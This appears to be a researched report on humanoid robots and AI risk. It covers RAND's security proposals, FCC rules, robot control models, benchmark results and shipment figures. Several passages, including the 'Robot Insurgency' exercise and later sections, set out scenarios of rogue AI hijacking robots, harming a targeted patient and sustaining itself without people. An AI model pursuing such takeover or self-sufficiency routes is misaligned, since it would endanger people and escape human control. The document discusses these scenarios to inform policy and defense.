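Vermeer and colleagues recommend three levels of protection. Engineers should first design robots that fail safely, for example by moving to a safe place when something goes wrong. The robots should then meet requirements for physical and computer security. Finally, laws should make manufacturers liable for harm, set standards and ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

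Their more specific suggestions include:

- keeping AGI out of the systems that control a robot's movements, and using narrower AI there instead;
- installing software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations;
- limiting speed and grip strength, so that a robot caring for an elderly person could not easily injure them;
- fitting receivers that make robots keep away from sensitive sites or shut down safely;
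- banning weapons on civilian robots.

Some of these measures conflict with one another, or with what companies want to sell. A robot that accepts wireless commands from an authorised controller is easier to stop in an emergency, but attackers can also target the connection. Updating robots only by cable would make a mass hijacking harder, but it would delay urgent repairs to robots that rarely return to an authorised station. The most basic recommendation, to give a robot only the abilities it needs for its job, conflicts with the idea of a general-purpose humanoid, which is meant to do jobs its builders did not foresee.

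Vermeer and colleagues know that this would be expensive. They think the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. They think few restrictions would be worthwhile everywhere, and doubt that governments could easily enforce bans on large numbers of machines, so the restrictions they propose depend on the setting. They would allow a robot vacuum cleaner in an ordinary home or office, but not in the Oval Office. They argue for acting early because designs are still cheap to change.

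In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the approval they need to be sold in the United States. According to Conventus Law's *What You Need to Know*, the reasons include the risk that robots could collect sensitive information, help foreign intelligence services or be manipulated remotely.

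The ban does not affect robots that people already own. Quartz (2026) reported that it also leaves out models the FCC had already approved and sales to the federal government. A bill the House of Representatives passed the same month, described in Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), would restrict some of those federal sales by limiting the Defense Department's purchases of humanoids from foreign adversaries. Neither measure would make an American robot more secure. Both make much more sense as protection against a foreign manufacturer or government than against a criminal or a rogue AI, which could exploit a flaw in a robot from anywhere.

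### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also asked officials and analysts what they would do if AI took over robots and other machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to decide what to recommend to the president.

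In the first of the exercise's two turns, a huge cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

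The players' main difficulty was deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they would regard it as an act of war and want to deter further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If rogue AI agents had launched it, the players would want China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They couldn't easily do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

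Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and they would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines in case attackers had taken over the software. Alt and colleagues describe the same problem on a smaller scale.

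The exercise is useful evidence about how prepared the government is, but it can't show that such an attack is likely or even possible. RAND wrote the attack into the scenario, so the players had to accept that AI agents could seize all these systems at once. The results also come from only four groups, made up mostly of analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

Despite its name, the exercise gives robots a fairly small part. They are one target on a list that includes power stations and water systems, and the crisis would still be a national emergency without them. Smith and colleagues explain that a rogue AGI would be a "cyberentity" and act "at least initially" through computer systems. Although these researchers worry about robots, their position is close to the view that dangerous AI needs no body.

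Hijacking therefore only partly supports the pathway claim. As in the care-home example, an AI that injures someone through a hijacked humanoid fits the claim. But the AI has to hack the robot first, and an AI that could take over thousands of humanoids could probably take over many other things. The claim depends on how much more harm the AI could do with the humanoids than without them.

Humanoid robots would probably add little to the danger in the attack on Californian ports that Vermeer and colleagues imagine, because other machines could do nearly all of the work. They would make more difference indoors, among people. A hacker who controlled a robot on a hospital ward could tamper with a chosen patient's medicine, whereas cutting off the hospital's electricity would endanger everyone in it. Humanoids would also be more useful to an AI that needed physical work done over a long period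 and wanted to avoid hiring people.

A single owner poses a different danger from hackers because the owner already controls the robots and can give them orders without breaking in. Better security would protect the public from hackers, but it would also make it harder for anyone else to stop the owner.

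## How AI controls a humanoid robot, and how reliably

A humanoid's abilities limit what an owner or a hijacker can do with it. Humanoids on sale in 2026 could walk and dance well, but AI was still poor at using robots to handle everyday objects. Engineers teach these two skills in different ways, which helps explain why a robot that can perform on stage may be unable to plug in a charger.

### Why walking came first

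Engineers train humanoids to walk mostly in simulation, using reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error. Thousands of virtual copies of the robot try to walk at the same time. Each copy earns points for staying upright and going the right way, and the training process makes the movements that earned points more likely. Because a simulation never matches a real robot exactly, engineers vary the simulated robot's weight and how slippery the floor is, so that it learns to handle a range of conditions. They train robots to dance in much the same way, except that the copies earn points for following a recording of a human dancer.

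Picking up a sock is much harder for a robot than dancing. A dancing robot doesn't need to recognise anything or change its routine, and a simulator can predict fairly well what happens when a stiff foot lands on a hard floor. A sock changes shape whenever the robot touches it, the robot's fingers hide part of it from the cameras, and a slight slip can ruin the attempt. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators can't fully reproduce the physics of objects in contact, or the errors of real cameras and motors.

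The language models behind chatbots can't by themselves make a humanoid walk. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), a study published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. None got it to stand up after a fall, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each command. Controlling a robot like this in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every few seconds. The researchers concluded that today's leading models need a separate, already trained controller to operate a humanoid. An AI that broke into a humanoid would therefore have to use the robot's own walking software, much as a human hijacker would.

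### From pictures and words to movements

For tasks done with the hands, many robots use a vision-language-action model, the most common kind of robot foundation model. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers developed the idea. In 2022 they built SayCan, in which a language model divided a chore into steps. To clean up a spill, for example, a robot had to get a rag and go to the spill, and the language model could rule out a placemat as a poor substitute for a rag. Other software had to move the robot's arm, which turned out to be the harder part of many tasks.

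The following year, Google's researchers solved part of the problem with RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. They started with a model already trained on images and text, so it could match the word "banana" to a picture of one. They then trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could turn a camera image and an instruction into a position and rotation for the gripper at the end of the robot's arm.

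Most demonstrations of this kind come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot by wearing a virtual reality headset or by moving a pair of "leader" arms that the robot's arms copy. The robot records its camera images, joint positions and movements, and someone adds a description such as "put the plate in the rack". The model receives one moment from a recording and predicts what the operator did next. Training then adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the operator's real movement.

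There are two common ways for the model to express movements. RT-2 wrote them as tokens, the small units in which language models read and write text. Suppose a robot's hand can move up to 5 centimetres left or right with each command, and engineers divide this range into 256 steps of about 0.4 millimetres. Step 128 then means "stay still", and step 140 means "move about 5 millimetres to the right". A language model can learn to write these numbers as it learns to write words, but producing them this way is slow. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second.

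Many newer systems attach a separate action module to the model instead. The module starts with a random series of movements and corrects it in a few rounds until it resembles what an operator would have done. The tests in *RoboInF* (2026) show how this works with GR00T N1.7, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA:

1. GR00T receives the current camera images, the instruction, and 14 numbers describing the robot's joints and grippers.
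2. Its action module produces the next 40 movements in four rounds of correction.
3. The robot carries out the first 20 of them.
4. GR00T discards the rest, takes new images and starts again.

Planning several movements at once makes the robot faster and smoother, but it also makes the robot act on old information. If it planned 20 movements at once and made 20 a second, it would act for a whole second without taking account of a cup that someone had just moved.

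Some companies divide the work between a large model and a small one. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, a large model interprets the scene several times a second, while a much smaller one adjusts the joints 200 times a second. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, released the following month, ran its large part on remote servers and a small part on the robot.

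A newer design, the world action model, also predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. Ordinary vision-language-action models "react, but they don't imagine," according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. A robot that predicts a glass will tip over is more likely to choose a different movement. Developers can also train world action models on ordinary video, which is much more plentiful than teleoperated demonstrations. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), for example, describes how Black Forest Labs, a German company better known for image generators, adapted a model trained on video, images and audio to control robots.

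### How often the robots succeed

Companies' own results can look very good. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a test by Physical Intelligence, a company that makes AI for many kinds of robots. One of its models ran a laundry robot at a cleaning business and worked autonomously 92% of the time. Another robot with the same model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. These results are more convincing because they come from real workplaces. However, 92% is a share of running time, so it doesn't measure how many pieces of laundry the robot handled correctly or how much help it needed in the other 8%.

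Different tests of the same models have produced very different success rates. *LM-X* (2026) compares the new model it introduces with GR00T and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. All three were trained on demonstrations of seven real tasks and had 20 attempts at each. The new model succeeded 73.5% of the time on average, but only 40% of the time at inserting a battery. Chen and colleagues, from universities in several countries, tested ten models on 18 other real tasks, with ten attempts at each. NVIDIA runs a third test, RoboLab, entirely in simulation.

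| Test | Tasks | Attempts per model | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-X | 7 real tasks | 140 | 36.4% | 50.7% |
| RoboDojo | 18 real tasks | 180 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| RoboLab | 120 simulated tasks | 1,200 | 28.0% | 7.2% |

GR00T did better than π0.5 in the first test and much worse in the other two, although RoboLab used a slightly older version of GR00T. A robot model's success rate therefore means little unless we know what the tasks were and who chose them. RoboDojo deserves the most weight because no company takes part in its official testing, and three people score a recording of each attempt double-blind. RoboLab's low score for GR00T is also fairly believable, since NVIDIA had no reason to make its own model look bad.

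The best model in RoboDojo's real-world test, π0.5, scored 12.8%. It stacked bowls in six out of ten attempts but never inserted a charger. Expert human operators, controlling the same kinds of arms remotely, succeeded every time. Each had spent more than 1,500 hours operating robots, but their success shows that the machines were physically capable of all 18 tasks and that the AI was the limitation.

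These were pairs of arms above a table, so the AI had no legs to balance. The same tasks would probably have been harder with a walking humanoid.

The models did much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In the simulated part of RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues changed the background and lighting and scattered up to 25 extra objects around the table. The model with the best overall results scored about 22 out of 100 in the standard scenes, with credit for partly finished tasks, but less than 2 in the changed scenes. The score for π0.5 fell from about 21 to 6. Models also did very badly on tasks where they had to work out what an unfamiliar instruction meant. No model completed more than 1.67% of these tasks, while human operators completed about 80%.

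A robot can complete a task without doing it the way its user asked. *RoboInF* tested instructions about how to do a task and showed that success rates alone miss violations of them. For example, a robot that delivers coffee to the right table has succeeded by the usual measure, even if it passes close to a sleeping baby that the user told it to avoid. This kind of failure may matter more for safety than dropping the cup.

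Older evidence comes from ordinary warehouse work. According to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), Amazon's Vulcan arm, which takes goods from crowded shelves, tried to remove 5,157 items in early 2025 and succeeded with 4,690, or 90.9%. But it had already passed about 19.4% of requests to human workers because it couldn't find a way to reach the item. If it attempted all the others, it completed about 73% of all requests. That is much better than the results in RoboDojo, but Vulcan did one job, in a place that Amazon had arranged for it.

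### How small errors add up

Most household chores have many steps, so a robot that succeeds at 90% of steps can still fail at a chore more often than it succeeds. Suppose a chore has ten steps, the robot has the same chance of success at each, and one failure ruins the chore. If the chance of completing each step is *p*, the chance of completing all ten is *p*¹⁰, which is about 35% when *p* is 90%.

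| Success per step | Ten-step chore | Fifty-step chore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% hardly changes how a short demonstration looks, but it means the robot will usually finish a ten-step chore instead of usually failing.

Robots can reach the same result by noticing their mistakes and trying again. If a robot succeeds at 90% of steps, recognises every failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, it completes 99% of steps. The ten-step chore then succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the robot is no better at any single attempt. People finish chores reliably partly because they pick up the things they drop.

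Today's robot models are bad at correcting their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that when a robot failed to line up a key, or to pass it from one hand to the other, many models made the movement for inserting it anyway. A likely reason is that models learn from skilled operators, who make few mistakes and so rarely demonstrate how to correct one. A small error puts the robot in a position that wasn't in its training data, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, so errors tend to build up. Demonstrations of operators recovering from mistakes should help more than additional demonstrations of perfect work, which would do little to solve the problem.

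### Brooks's case against the humanoids

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes the best-known argument that humanoids will remain too clumsy to matter. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that billions of dollars of training won't give today's humanoids skilled hands. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks also calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

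Brooks's main reason is touch. Human hands contain thousands of sensors that detect pressure, slipping and vibration. When researchers numbed a volunteer's fingertips, lighting a match became slow and clumsy, even though the volunteer could still see the match and move every finger. Several companies hope to train humanoids on videos of people doing chores, but a video doesn't record how hard someone is gripping an egg. Brooks adds that AI learned to handle speech, images and text only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and prepare them, which nobody has done for touch.

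Brooks also thinks that walking humanoids are dangerous to stand near. A two-legged robot uses powerful motors to keep its balance, and if it falls, it can hit someone very hard. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized one. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and its centre of gravity has twice as far to fall, so its fall releases sixteen times as much energy. Humanoids are also hard to make safe in an emergency, because cutting the power, which would stop a factory robot arm, makes a standing humanoid collapse.

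Brooks still expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, but he doesn't think they will look like people or today's humanoids. They might have wheels for feet, for example, and people might keep calling them humanoids out of habit. If he is right, the form claim will be true only in a loose sense, because robots will be common and will do many human jobs, but few will look like the metal people in films.

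### What has changed since

Brooks's argument about touch is a good one against learning from video alone, but robots can have other sensors. Vulcan, for instance, controls how hard it pushes so that it can move goods aside without damaging them. RoboDojo's tasks also don't require the sensitivity of a human hand, because human operators completed all of them through robot arms that had nothing like it. But the operators used a lifetime of experience of how objects feel to judge by eye how a robot should grip them, and an AI without that experience might need much more help from its sensors. Some chores, such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag, are also ones a person could hardly do through such arms.

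More data may also improve reliability, though perhaps slowly. Huxiu reports results for Robin, another of Amazon's arms, which picks up parcels. After Amazon trained a model on records of Robin's real grasps to predict which ones would work, Robin's success rate rose from 92.28% to 93.73%, which means it failed almost a fifth less often. That is useful in a busy warehouse, but Amazon had an unusually large number of robots to learn from, and the task requires little dexterity.

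Progress in simulation has been much faster. In September 2026, Black Forest Labs set a RoboLab record with FLUX 3 Action, which NVIDIA lists at 42.9%. By early December, a system called AMP1 had succeeded in 86.0% of its 3,000 attempts, including 79% of those at the most complex tasks. NVIDIA classes AMP1 as an agentic language model, which plans and acts over many steps, rather than a vision-language-action model such as π0.5. NVIDIA also finds that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as in a separate test with real robots. However, the rankings can match even if RoboLab's success rates are all far too high, so AMP1 might do much worse with a real robot.

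General-purpose AI has also improved at robotics. In the tests Berman and colleagues published in July, language models directly controlling a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could specify exactly where a robot's gripper should go. Williams reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes, and that its fifth attempt to paint the Golden Gate Bridge was very good. Astra was briefly the highest-rated model on RoboDojo, ahead of models made specifically for robots.

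Roboticists disagree about how much this matters. Astra stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams, "Currently it's not very useful." Another student, Zeyu Shen of Princeton, doubts that models like Astra will take over robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes and are far too large to run on a robot. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually both reason and move well. Williams expects Astra to speed up robotics either way, by producing simulated worlds and training data for smaller models.

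Brooks could accept most of this. Nobody has yet shown a humanoid as dexterous as a competent cleaner or cook, and the most impressive numbers come from simulations. But the results weaken his argument as a long-term forecast. He expected dexterity to require a new tradition of collecting touch data, but some of the largest recent gains have come from general improvements in AI, which are continuing quickly. These gains also bear on whether skilled robots or very capable digital AI will arrive first. If language models learn to control robots well, the AI that people worry about in data centres may also be the AI that controls the robots.

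### How much clumsiness protects people

Many people who think the robots are too limited to matter are thinking of useful work, and there they have a good case. To run a laboratory or repair a power station for an AI, robots would need to complete thousands of steps with very few mistakes. Robots like those in RoboDojo would be almost useless for this, and the AI would do far better to hire people.

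Clumsiness protects people less when an attack has to succeed only once. Suppose someone controls 20 robots, and each has a 10% chance of starting a fire in a different building. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The failed attempts would alert people, so the attacker might not get a second chance, but at least one fire would probably have started already.

A human attacker could also avoid the AI's limits by operating a robot remotely. In RoboDojo, people using the same kinds of arms completed all the tasks that the AI mostly failed. One person can control only one or two robots this way, but that might be enough for a single assault.

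The gap between the operators and the AI also matters for forecasts. To the extent that robots fail because of their software, a manufacturer could make the ones already in homes and warehouses much more capable with an update. If the cause were weak motors or stiff joints, people would have to buy new robots before the danger grew.

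## How many humanoid robots exist and what they do

A software update can only improve robots that already exist, and nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. Market researchers agree that shipments are growing very fast, but their totals for the same period can differ by more than half.

### Counting the robots

The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). The China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, an industry body, counted about 20,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to the website CNMRA.

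Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ just as widely. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 19,100 shipments, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the alliance's claim of more than 30,000. Estimates from two other research firms, Counterpoint and IDC, fall in between. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives IDC's figure for those six months, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts shipments for all of 2025 at over 18,000.

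| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | over 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | about 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | about 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| The Chinese alliance (Chinese makers only) | about 20,000 | over 30,000 |

Unitree's sales in 2025 help explain why the estimates differ. Omdia credited the company with 4,200 humanoids, according to Eurasia Magazine. Unitree replied that it had delivered more than 5,500 to customers and built more than 6,500, according to Caixin Global's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026). Its stock market prospectus then gave 5,215 sold, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). A count can therefore change by a thousand or more depending on whether it covers robots built, delivered or sold. Many estimates also rely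 on the companies' own figures.

There is no agreed definition of a humanoid either. Some counts include robots with wheels instead of legs, and many of the robots are small. CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, so most were smaller than the adult-sized robots in films.

Counterpoint Research, which has the most recent figures, counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. The total for the first nine months was 38,000, so reaching the company's August forecast of more than 50,000 for the year would take only about 12,000 more in the last quarter. Adding the nine-month total to the counts for 2024 and 2025 gives roughly 54,000 to 61,000 humanoids shipped by the end of September. Some of those will have broken by now, and the total leaves out most of the robots that companies built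 for their own use.

### The Chinese lead

Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and that Chinese customers bought more than 85%. Other reports mix up these two measures. Gasgoo gives China 77.9% of the market, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives it 95% from the same IDC data. The lower figure is probably the share of robots that stayed in China, and the higher one the share that Chinese companies made.

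The alliance estimates that Chinese makers exported about 30% of their humanoids in 2025, and that about 30% of those exports went to North America. That is about 9% of their output, so the American restrictions on new foreign models affect a fairly small part of their business.

AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, was the largest maker in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint credits it with 9,700 humanoids, or 43% of the world total, and Unitree with more than 7,000, or 31%. In the third quarter their shares fell to 28.8% and 26.1%, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). They fell mainly because UBTECH, a third Chinese company, went from about 1,000 robots in the first six months to more than 3,000 in the next three. Its new robots for greeting visitors were selling well.

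AgiBot is growing more slowly than it predicted. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during the year. Counterpoint's figures imply that it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September, so it would need to ship almost 26,000 in the last three months to reach even the lower number.

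### Shows, training data and factories

Over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment or into research and data production, according to Counterpoint. Le Fil Robotique's *À quelle distance sont les humanoïdes chinois d'un véritable « moment ChatGPT » ?* (2026) divides this into 33.6% and 27%. It is an AI-generated summary, but its numbers agree with Counterpoint's total. Applying the shares to 22,000 robots gives these rough numbers:

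| Use | What it includes | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Dancing, boxing and other shows, often with rented robots | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Research and data production | Robots in universities, laboratories and training centres | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | Reception work, guided tours, shops and pharmacies | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | Handling parts, sorting and inspection | 13% | 2,900 |
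| Warehousing and logistics | Moving and sorting goods | 5% | 1,100 |

Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% of shipments in the same six months in "industrial and commercial" use, a category that TechRepublic does not define. Counterpoint's factory, warehouse and service robots add up to only 37%, so Smart Analytics Global is probably including many robots that Counterpoint puts elsewhere. These may well include robots used for paid performances, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. Adding paid performances to the 37% gives 70.6%. Robots that businesses buy to collect training data could also account for part of the difference. The 70% figure therefore does not show that most humanoids work in factories.

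The categories overlap too. Counterpoint notes that shops and unstaffed pharmacies have become important places to gather training data, so a robot that fetches medicine may also be collecting data. The website Le Fil Robotique cites unnamed analysts who expect 50% to 70% of the humanoids built in 2026 to serve mainly to collect data. That is far above Counterpoint's 27% for research and data production together, and some of the gap may come from robots with two purposes.

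The market breakdown is different when measured by revenue instead of by number of robots. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts manufacturing at 17% of 2025 revenue. A few expensive factory robots can bring in as much money as many small dancing ones.

Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says that humanoids in factories and warehouses are still mainly in pilot projects. AgiBot says it has more than 1,000 robots in Chinese factories. It also says its first workstation took about four months to set up, but later ones took a week or two. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

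A robot's efficiency affects whether it is worth buying. Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker cited by Le Fil Robotique, calculates that an industrial humanoid should cost about 160,000 yuan ($22,300), including maintenance, to pay for itself in two years if it replaces a worker who earns 80,000 yuan a year. A robot half as efficient as the worker would take four years, unless it worked twice as many hours.

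State support also makes demand hard to judge. Chan reports that humanoid orders in China totalled more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025, and that many came from state-owned companies, which wanted robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. These are real sales, but they don't show that private companies would buy as many.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together took 18%. The share would have to quadruple in about a year, which seems very unlikely while most of the work is pilot projects.

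### Tesla's targets

Tesla announced plans to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids for its own factories in 2025 but made only a few hundred, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way".

Later reports seem to conflict. In mid-July, Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, had not started production. In September, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week there. But in December, Musk said that large-scale production might come around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

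These reports are compatible because they describe different stages. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in test batches during the spring, then started a new production line in the factory space where it used to build two of its car models. That line is running far below its intended capacity of a million robots a year. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla described the work in October as an "Early Ramp".

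In early December 2026, Tesla was making Optimus in quantity but not selling it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that most of the robots stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do specific tasks in supervised areas. Tesla doesn't plan to sell this version, because the commercial one has to be more durable and reliable. Lambert attributes the delay in deliveries to the robot's hands, durability and AI, and adds that Boston Dynamics faces the same problems with its own humanoid.

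If Tesla has built 300 robots a week since mid-August, it has made nearly 5,000, about as many as it promised for 2025. This is a rough guess because Tesla had never published a production count when Humanoid.guide examined its record in July. Claims of more than 50,000 do not come from the company.

### Figure and Agility at work

Figure, a Californian company, has built far fewer robots but has a better record of useful work. Its Figure 02 humanoid spent eleven months in a pilot at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. According to Humanoid.guide's summary of Figure's own account, the robot worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars. It placed more than 99% of the parts accurately on each shift.

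This is much more than a demonstration, but it is a small amount of labour. The robot worked ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday, so a single machine that never missed a shift would have worked about 2,400 hours in eleven months, roughly twice Figure's total. A person working 40 hours a week would reach Figure's total in about 31 weeks. The task was the same every day, which suits robots that cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings. Figure has since retired these robots and sent a newer model to the plant to put parts in order for the production line.

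Agility Robotics, based in Oregon, reports that its humanoid, Digit, has worked more than 65,000 hours for nine customers, including the logistics company GXO and a Toyota factory in Canada. That is about 50 times the hours Figure reports at BMW, though hours alone don't measure how much work a robot gets done. Omdia estimates that Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025.

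### Unitree's prices and profits

Unitree makes money by selling cheap robots to people who want to experiment with them. Prices start at $4,900 for the R1 Air, $13,500 for the G1 and $29,900 for the larger H2, before tax and shipping. A university can buy a G1 for a research project even if the robot can't do any paid work. Most of the company's revenue comes from universities and laboratories, and only about 9% from industrial sales, according to Le Fil Robotique.

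Unitree made a profit of 278 million yuan ($41 million) on revenue of 1.7 billion yuan in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it made 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). These totals include its robot dogs. Based on the average price in its prospectus, humanoids brought in about half of its 2025 revenue.

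Investors value Unitree as much more than a supplier of research robots. The company listed in Shanghai in August at 150.8 yuan a share, which valued it at about 61 billion yuan, according to Chi and Zhang (2026), in *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments*. On 1 December the shares were at 745.7 yuan, which implies a value of around 300 billion yuan. At its 2026 rate of profit, Unitree would need nearly 600 years to earn that much. Investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October.

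Unitree's most frightening machine, the GD01, is piloted by a human rather than autonomous. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as nine feet (2.7 metres) tall and strong enough to knock down walls, with a cockpit in its chest for the pilot.

### Home robots and their human helpers

Few humanoids do housework, and those few still need human help. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing that brings a robot with mechanical arms to customers' homes. It can sort shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, but a human cleaner comes with it. One customer found the robot "amazing" to watch, but not very efficient and a bit too big for a small home.

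The helper can also work remotely. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO home robot in October 2025, it planned for its staff to operate the robot during chores that the AI couldn't yet manage. This lets a company sell a robot before its AI is ready and collect training data from real homes, but a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras. Remote operation saves little labour if each robot needs its own operator, so the business makes sense only if the AI gradually takes over.

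Forecasts for home robots vary widely. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told Campbell that every household may have a small robot in ten years, doing the laundry and grilling steaks. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years. Wang has a commercial interest in his forecast, and the more cautious one fits better with how badly today's models handle unfamiliar rooms.

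### How far the form claim holds

Human-shaped machines run by AI are now ordinary commercial products, and their number grows several-fold each year. To that extent, the form claim is more accurate than it was in 2024, but it is still wrong as a description of advanced AI in general. The total number of humanoids ever shipped is far smaller than the number of people who use a popular chatbot in a single day.

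Humanoids are rare even among robots. MERICS reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, most of which were fixed machines built for a single purpose. Many humanoids also use little advanced AI. A dancing robot repeats a routine, and a robot in a training centre often copies its operator's movements. Of the 22,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's count, only the service, factory and warehouse robots, about 8,000 in all, have jobs that regularly require AI to work out what to do, and people help some of them.

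The share will probably rise. IDC forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000. Industry-wide forecasts have so far tended to be too low, unlike the targets of Tesla and AgiBot. IDC's forecast assumes growth of nearly 95% a year, which implies about 35,000 humanoids in 2026, but IDC counted almost 25,000 in the first half of that year. In early June, Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 for the year, and it had raised its forecasts by the end of the month, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

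Even 510,000 humanoids would be fewer than the industrial robots China made in 2025. Many of those humanoids may not have legs. IDC expects wheeled humanoids to be among the fastest-growing kinds, with sales more than doubling each year, because they are stable and most of their work is indoors. Software will keep spreading faster than robots can, because it is much cheaper to copy.

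## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

Software is easy to copy, but every copy runs on machines that people maintain. Technicians replace failed servers, engineers run the power stations, and miners and factory workers supply the materials for new chips. An AI that killed all these people would soon lose its electricity. This is the strongest reason to think that robot bodies matter. Even if an AI needed only an internet connection to become dangerous, it would need machines that can do physical work to keep running without people.

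### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, set out a milestone called self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She wanted something more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that people disagreed about whether it already existed. AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely after every human "suddenly dropped dead".

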